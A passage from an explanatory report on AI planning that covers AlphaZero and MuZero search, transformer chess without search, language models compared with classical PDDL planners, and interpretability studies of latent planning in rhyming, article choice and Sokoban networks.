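Silver and colleagues describe in words how a simulation picks its moves. It favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the network and a high average value. In the formula that DeepMind published for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the simulation follows the move with the highest

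Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P is the probability that the network assigned to the move before the search. N is the number of simulations that have chosen a move from this position, and n is the number that chose this move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations.

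| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, Q | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Network's probability, P | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Visits, n | 84 | 16 |
| Bonus, cP√N / (1 + n) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Score | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Move A has the better average, but the next simulation tries B because the search has explored it so little. If that simulation returns a value of −0.60, B's average falls to 0.20 and its score to 0.37. A still scores 0.38, so the following simulation tries A. When time runs out, the program can play the move with the most visits, which here is A.

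The bonus makes the search selective without permanently excluding any move. For example, the bonus for an untried move with a probability of 0.01 grows from 0.10 after 100 simulations to 0.28 after 800. But if the network badly underrates a winning move, the search may run out of time before exploring it properly.

AlphaZero plays against itself and trains its network on the results of the games and searches. Training moves the network's values towards the actual results of the games, and its probabilities towards each move's share of the visits in the search. In the example, A received 84 of the first 101 simulations, so training would push its probability from 70% towards 83%. The next search then starts from better probabilities and produces better targets for the network.

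AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out what position each move led to. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the results of its moves instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third produces move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so the hidden state can omit any details of the board or screen that those predictions don't need.

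MuZero then searched within this learned model, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its model of Go remained reliable in searches of ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as those in its training. In the Atari games, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. Even the version of MuZero designed to learn from less data needed 200 million frames per Atari game, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to learn a game within a few hundred actions.

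On Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training.

### Training search into a network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind later tested how far a neural network could replace search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken 8,864 days if run one after another. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To choose a move, the program predicts this chance for every legal move and plays the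 one with the highest.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Memorising positions cannot explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested the model on 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in the training data, and entered it in a tournament against other programs.

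| Player | Searches during play | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | no | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | no | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

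Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. With 400 simulations, its rating is 440 points higher than that of its value network alone. On the usual scale, a player with that advantage scores about 93%, so search adds a lot even to a very good network. Better training can close some of the gap. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that changing how the training targets represent Stockfish's evaluations allowed the transformer to match AlphaZero with 400 simulations on puzzles. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed to play well rather than to copy a search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks play better than their own at a similar size, with less computation.

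The transformer's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical errors more than people do, and that people resign lost positions while programs play on. Playing on matters because the transformer had trouble finishing games. When several moves all have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, the predictions give no basis for choosing the quickest win, and the transformer may switch between winning plans without completing any. For play on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that let Stockfish choose the move whenever the best five moves all scored above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little search, though only in positions that were already won.

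### Searching in written reasoning

Another DeepMind project, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), restored search in two ways. Software could run a tree search around a language model, or the model could write out a search as text before choosing a move. Reasoning models do something similar to the second method on all kinds of problems, but without a prescribed format.

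Suppose a reasoning model has to solve the problem of the driver at the closed bridge. It might propose delivering the three western parcels first, calculate that the van would then reach the pharmacy too late, and go back to consider taking the detour at once. In this search, the model proposes an option, simulates it and backtracks when it fails. The model may also use its general knowledge to come up with options nobody listed, such as phoning the pharmacy to ask whether someone could wait.

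A* does the same things with more safeguards. It calculates each new state by an exact rule, keeps every unexplored option on a list, and stops only when it has found a solution or the list is empty. A reasoning model can imitate these steps in text, but it isn't guaranteed to follow them. It may add up the minutes wrongly, forget an option it meant to return to, consider the same option repeatedly, or answer before it has found a plan that works. Planning researchers call a planner *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A reasoning model may succeed often, but it is neither sound nor complete.

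### PDDL and classical planners

Researchers can compare language models with conventional planners by giving both the same problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and builds on STRIPS. A domain file defines the types of objects, the facts that can hold and the possible actions. A task file lists the particular objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. For example, an action for driving a truck between cities might look like this:

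```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The words with question marks stand for any truck and any two cities. The preconditions are that the truck is in the first city and that a road connects the two cities. The effects are that the truck is no longer in the first city and is now in the second.

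A state is a set of facts. In the notation of Kokel and colleagues, an action is possible in state s if s contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

(s \ del) ∪ add,

which is s without the facts that the action deletes and with those that it adds. If a truck is in Paris with a package on board, driving to London deletes the fact that the truck is in Paris and adds the fact that it is in London. The fact that the package is in the truck remains, so the package travels too.

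A classical planner can derive a heuristic from this file without human help. One common method is to solve an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. In that problem, a truck that drives from Paris to London is also still in Paris, so it never needs to drive back and a plan is easy to find. The planner uses the length of that plan as the heuristic for the real problem. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) explains how Fast Downward, a widely used planner, can combine such a heuristic with others. Fast Downward runs greedy searches until it finds a plan, then uses weighted A* to look for better ones in the remaining time.

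Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a validator that checks each action's preconditions against the current state, then tests whether the goal holds at the end. As far as anyone knows, finding a plan can take exponentially longer as problems grow, so even a planner that is complete in theory can run out of time or memory.

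### The case that language models cannot plan

For several years, the best-known sceptics about planning in language models were Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. In 2022 they created PlanBench. Its most used part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The problems have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. The group also made Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but gives the actions and facts misleading names.

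Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that the best model without long reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no such model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised names back, it still solved only 10%. They argued that the models were retrieving approximate matches from their training text, because renaming the actions would not affect a system that reasoned about the structure of the problems.

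OpenAI's o1-preview weakened this argument. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of a version that used random strings as names. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" but criticised its reliability. On 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.63%. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and gave a complete but impossible plan for 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems and took about 40 seconds on each, whereas Fast Downward solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

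Their preferred alternative, LLM-Modulo, pairs a language model with a validator that rejects faulty plans until the model produces a valid one. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group concluded that reasoning models could replace the language model and would be a much better, though still fallible, source of candidate plans.

Goebel and Zips found a similar gap on 93 problems in five domains. The best of nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025 were o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, which each solved 63.4% of the problems. Fast Downward solved all but two. Many of the models' plans failed partway through. Even for o1, which did best on this measure, only 73.4% of planned steps could be carried out.

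### Language models against the competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) sets a much harder test of 360 new tasks, with 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some need more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not run code. An established validator called VAL checked every plan. The competing planners were Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and the older LAMA. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

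Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the classical planners Scorpion Maidu, DecStar and LAMA solved 234, 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek R1 157, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-3.5 none. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use its knowledge of trucks and elevators. The table shows how many of each domain's 45 tasks the best classical planner overall and two of the models solved, with ordinary names and with random ones.

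| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
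| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. A model that finds the pattern can write out the rest without searching. The models trailed the planners in Rovers, where routes and resources interact, and in Sokoban, where a bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. They also trailed in Miconic, an elevator domain where all three planners solved every task. A valid plan is simple to devise there, since the elevator can carry passengers one at a time, but with up to 470 passengers the plan is long, and a single wrong step makes it invalid.

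Gemini leads Scorpion Maidu by only 11 tasks. It solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that chance can shift a domain's result by a few tasks. The planners also have different strengths. In Spanner, for example, DecStar solved 38 tasks and LAMA only 15. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. The results support the claim that the best models rival leading planners, but they don't show that the models have surpassed them.

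Random names do not fully disguise a problem. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on solutions in its training data. It never recognised the other four domains. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, its total should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains.

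Several of the plans exceed 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the elevator. This contradicts the view that language models lose track after a few dozen steps. The earlier argument from names is also much weaker now, since Gemini kept 94% of its score when every name was meaningless. GPT-5 kept 74%, so ordinary names still helped it considerably.

The criticisms about reliability and cost still apply. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and the study relied on VAL to identify the valid plans, so someone using the model alone would not know which plans to trust. Corrêa and colleagues also did not repeat the test with unsolvable problems, on which o1-preview had done badly. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached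 its limit of 65,536 tokens, especially when the names were random.

A classical planner is usually the sensible choice for a problem already described in PDDL, but most problems do not come with a PDDL description. Language models can start from a description in ordinary language, and the study shows that the best of them can also handle much of the planning.

### Tests that models still failed

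Several studies from the same period reached much more pessimistic conclusions. None of them tested Gemini 3.1 Pro or anything newer, but some tested GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1, so the age of the models does not fully explain the disagreement.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them, so the player only has to walk to the box and keep pushing. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, and performance fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the token limit. Monti and colleagues call this wandering, because a systematic search would record the states it had visited and not return to them.

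However, a corridor requires almost no search. Solving it mainly requires counting its squares in a picture made of text characters, and an answer is correct only if it has exactly the right number of moves. Monti and colleagues identify counting as the main source of error. They also let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner, which helped only modestly. The model's files had syntax errors in only seven of 320 runs, but many described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned plans that were correct for that length but not for the actual corridor.

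In the abstract of an earlier version, Monti and colleagues called the drop after 25 moves a sign of a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the journal version, they attribute it to errors that accumulate as a model writes its answer. That explanation fits better with the valid plans of several hundred steps that Corrêa and colleagues found. PDDL gives each place and object a name, so a model does not have to count characters to locate the box.

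*ACPBench Hard* breaks planning into eight kinds of question, such as what an action would change or which step of a plan would fail first. Kokel and colleagues gave 1,040 questions from 13 domains to 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and GPT OSS 120B. The best scores were 44% for listing every action possible in a given state, by o1-preview, and 13% for naming an action that could never become possible, by GPT OSS 120B. When the study appeared at a conference in 2026, Kokel and colleagues still concluded that frontier models were far from planning reliably.

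This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, while reasoning models often need many thousands. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% at listing possible actions, yet it solved 157 of the 360 complete tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, which is unlikely if it seldom knew which actions were possible. The scoring was also strict, since one missing action made the whole list wrong. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%. A classical planner needs the full list because it might otherwise miss the only solution, but a model that recognises a good next step can manage without it. o1-preview scored 80% at choosing an action on a shortest route to the goal.

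Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 8-puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them run code. They accepted any valid solution. GPT-5-Thinking did best on the first attempt, solving 30% of the puzzles after seeing three examples of a simple search. It solved 68% when given up to three more attempts, each starting from where the last had failed, and hints that included the length of the shortest solution. It then took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle.

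The researchers then removed the need to work out which moves were legal. They showed each model the board, a list of legal moves and its previous move, and asked for one move at a time. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board position in every run, which ended the attempt.

Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of poor planning, since a model that knew its last move could at least have avoided undoing it. But the format also made planning harder. The model received only the current board and its last move, so it had to plan again at every move and could not tell whether it had seen the same board ten moves earlier. A player like this is sure to reach the goal only if its value estimate is good enough for every move to bring it closer. The chess transformer had the same weakness when it switched between winning plans, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol when the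 ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded its reasoning after every action. The 30% score on complete solutions is therefore better evidence that GPT-5-Thinking plans poorly than its zero in this last test.

### Any plan or the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues counted every valid plan as a success, whatever its length. Planning researchers call this *satisficing* planning, and call the search for a shortest or cheapest plan *optimal* planning. The difference is large in Blocksworld. Suppose ten blocks stand in one tower, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the others still stacked. This takes one move. But Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed a general recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, which here would take nine moves to dismantle the tower and eight to rebuild it. The recipe always works and needs almost no search, which helps to explain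 how a model can handle hundreds of blocks. A high score in Blocksworld is therefore not strong evidence of skill at comparing alternatives.

GPT-5-Thinking's 8-puzzle solutions were also inefficient. In the condition where it performed best, it used an average of 49 moves for puzzles that could be solved in 21.

Optimal planning is harder partly because finding a valid plan doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. A validator can confirm that each of 17 moves is legal and that the last one reaches the goal, but showing that 17 is the minimum requires ruling out every shorter plan. A* can do this if it has enough time and memory and a heuristic that never overestimates the number of moves left. Corrêa and colleagues did not test models on optimal planning, where they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage. They know of no method in which a language model generates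 the whole plan and guarantees that it is the shortest.

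## Evidence of plans inside neural networks

A validator can check a plan that a language model has written out, but networks also produce chess moves, code and verse without writing a plan first. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues does this, as does a language model that writes a poem without reasoning tokens. A network that produces one move or token at a time may choose each only to fit what came before, or it may already represent something it will produce later and choose its next output to suit. These two processes can look the same from outside, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to tell them apart.

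### Two conditions for a hidden plan

A language model carries more than text from one token to the next. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, at every token. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers in each hidden state, or about 333,000 numbers per token. When the model produces a later token, components called *attention heads* can copy information from the hidden states at earlier tokens. A model could therefore select a word early and use that choice several words later.

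*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

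They give the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example of meeting only the first condition. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably did not help produce "is".

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

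The simplest way to look for a plan is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and add up the results. If a probe can predict the last word of a line from the hidden state before the line begins, that hidden state contains information about the word.

A probe's ability to predict a network's later output from its hidden state doesn't show that the network uses that information to plan. A dispatcher who sees the list of parcels aboard a van may correctly predict that it will stop at a pharmacy, even if the driver reads each label only after finishing the previous delivery. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the model only has to add two each time.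 *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a probe may learn to work out the answer itself from other information in the hidden state.

The same doubt applies to an experiment in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random people, and the researchers tried to predict later guesses from the models' earlier hidden states. The predictions became much worse the further ahead the guess was. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on, eventually accounting for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

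Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that settles as the model's own text accumulates. But the models always chose the most likely token, which can lead to repetition, and a repeating sequence would be as easy to predict as 0, 2, 4, 6. Because the researchers changed nothing inside the models, this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

To test whether a network uses information, researchers change it and see how the network's behavior changes. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two prompts and replace a hidden state in one run with the matching state from the other. In *steering*, they add a list of numbers to the hidden state to push it towards a chosen concept. Both are like swapping the driver's parcel list for another. If the van then goes somewhere else, the driver was using the list, and if it also takes a different road from the start, the driver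 was using the list to plan the route.

### The couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known experiment uses rhyming couplets. Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

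The researchers had trained a second network to break down Haiku's internal activity into *features*, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line differs from the fourth word on, so the planned ending had affected the words before it. When they injected "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They repeated the injection with "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a silver moon, and its second line was originally about a peaceful night. With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's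 verdant green", where the meadow makes "green" a sensible ending.

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. In the carrot couplet, the same change had an effect only at the line break token. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised or the method may have missed the plan. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. Since outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's internal numbers, other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

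### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first studied a much shorter plan. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant". English requires "an" before a vowel sound, so the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

Researchers tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models could sometimes work out the answer but still chose the wrong word before it. On similar questions about numbers, for example, some wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out that one dog was left.

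Hanna and Ameisen found features inside the models for words such as "accountant" that were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default and need a plan only to write "an".

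Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the feature for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. They repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, including some that promote an article. They found the same kind of planning in "there is 1 dog left". This makes it less likely that the model is just treating "an accountant" as a single long word, because it is hard to see "is 1 dog left" as one word.

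This is good evidence that the largest Qwen model plans, but only across a single word. Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition.

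To test whether the earlier words of a line prepare for its rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the model's original line and from a line it had written while steered towards a new rhyme. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it complete both lines. If the words of the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that line easier to finish with it. The model did about equally well with both.

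The connections between features suggest that the model usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific word they were about to write, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen consider these features likely signs of planning for short phrases rather than whole lines.

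### Rhymes in other open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They did not need a second network to identify features. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its hidden states over 85 lines for each rhyme and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for lines rhyming with "pain" − average for lines rhyming with "sick").

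They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the model then produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. The rest of the line changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

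Maar and colleagues then tested whether such lines lead up to their rhymes. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as well. When the models answered questions, steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

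In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) instead asked where in the text a model keeps the information it uses. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. The probes detected information about the rhyme in the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme appeared. This signal was generally clearer in larger models. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

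The researchers then patched the hidden states of 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". They gave a model reading "fright" a hidden state from the run with "fear". If the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had changed the rhyme.

Patching the last word of the first line redirected completions in nearly all the models, but patching the line break did so only in Gemma-3-27B, where it redirected 63% of them. When Ma and Rui patched the line break at every layer at once, they redirected 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. The two larger models had readable rhyme information at the line break but apparently did not use it there.

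In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the last word works in the earlier layers and stops working as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Letting the other rhyme reach the line break only through those heads still redirected 57% of completions.

The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui tested steering on more prompts and found the same pattern in the three largest models. They caution that a hidden state inserted by researchers may affect the output in ways the model's own hidden state normally does not.

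### Why the studies seem to disagree

The table summarises what each group required and found in couplets.

| Study | Models | Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models | Changing rhyme features changes the ending, and the new line prepares for it | The first in larger models, little sign of the second |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Steering changes the ending, and the line leads to its rhyme without the first line | Both, though weaker in small models |
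| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Patching the line break changes the ending | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui mostly about where steering has to work to count as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues accepted steering at the last word of the first line, which worked in every model. At the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's measurements, which did not include Gemma2 9B.

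Evidence of a plan is more convincing at the line break than at a word such as "fright". Changing the hidden state at "fright" to resemble the one at "fear" is close to changing the prompt, so a model that only looked back for a rhyme at the last moment would respond the same way. A line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere in the model. But Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme and did not test whether the earlier words prepared for it, so their result for Gemma meets only the first condition. Maar and colleagues provide the evidence for the second.

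The disagreement about the second condition probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the model's input and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two versions of the second line. The model therefore had strong hints about the rhyme in both cases, which could hide a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only those words could indicate the rhyme. Their test can detect weaker preparation, including preparation that begins only a word or two before the end of the line.

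There is some evidence that a planned rhyme affects word choice only late in the line. In four couplets by Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering to two attention heads. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the choice of words only towards its end. This fits the phrases like "in the night" that Hanna and Ameisen found, and suggests that most open models keep a rhyme available and adjust the last few words to suit it. Haiku did much more when it rebuilt a line around "green".

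The studies also define the planned item differently. Haiku represented particular words, while Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards a family of rhymes. When they tried to make a model choose "night" over "light" or the reverse, they changed the chance of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) counted a model as planning only if it represented a specific later token in advance. Suppressing that representation also had to change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the planned token from the output. By this standard, the small model Gemma-2-2B did not plan when it answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but it did plan in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to write code that sorts pairs by their second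 element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. The model also improvised on similar tasks, so whether it plans can depend on the particular token.

The line break and the last token of the prompt are easy to confuse as planning sites. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two small models had the same kind of planning site as Haiku. A correction in July 2026 explained that the effective position was the last token of the prompt, just before the output began, and that the line break had no effect. A choice made just before the output is weak evidence of planning several words ahead.

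### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Plans are easier to study in games than in poems, because the rules determine what each move leads to. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. They found that the network's activity on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. In positions where the network favoured one clear line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The study provided early causal evidence that a network can look ahead in a single pass, but only over a few moves.

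In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found longer plans in a network that played Sokoban puzzles with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. Unlike MuZero, the network had no separate world model or search procedure. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves. It had a memory and passed information through its layers three times before each move.

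Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square, so they were far too simple to solve the puzzle themselves. They still did much better than probes that read the board directly. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

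To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. The researchers added numbers meaning "never" to squares on the short route, and numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Making these changes in the last layer led the network to solve the level by the longer walk in 98.8% of cases and by the longer push in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size. In the first layer, the changes worked for boxes in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

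The network's plans improved with more computing time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes before it acted. Over those passes, the plans read from the network predicted its later actions more and more accurately. During training, the network's ability to solve more levels after such a wait developed alongside these readable plans. It is not obvious why a network that only reacted to the current board would benefit from waiting.

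The arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets, along several routes at a time, which resembles search from both ends. Such a search can save a lot of work. If a route has ten steps with three choices at each, a forward search may have to consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle need to consider only 2 × 3⁵, or 486.

There is strong evidence that the plans guide behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network compares plans by their results, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which a longer route replaced a direct but blocked one. The account of the exact algorithm is also still an interpretation of the arrows. But this network comes closer than any of the language models to showing that an agent can use its internal predictions to look ahead, which the theorem on world models left open.

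### From a few words to a long strategy

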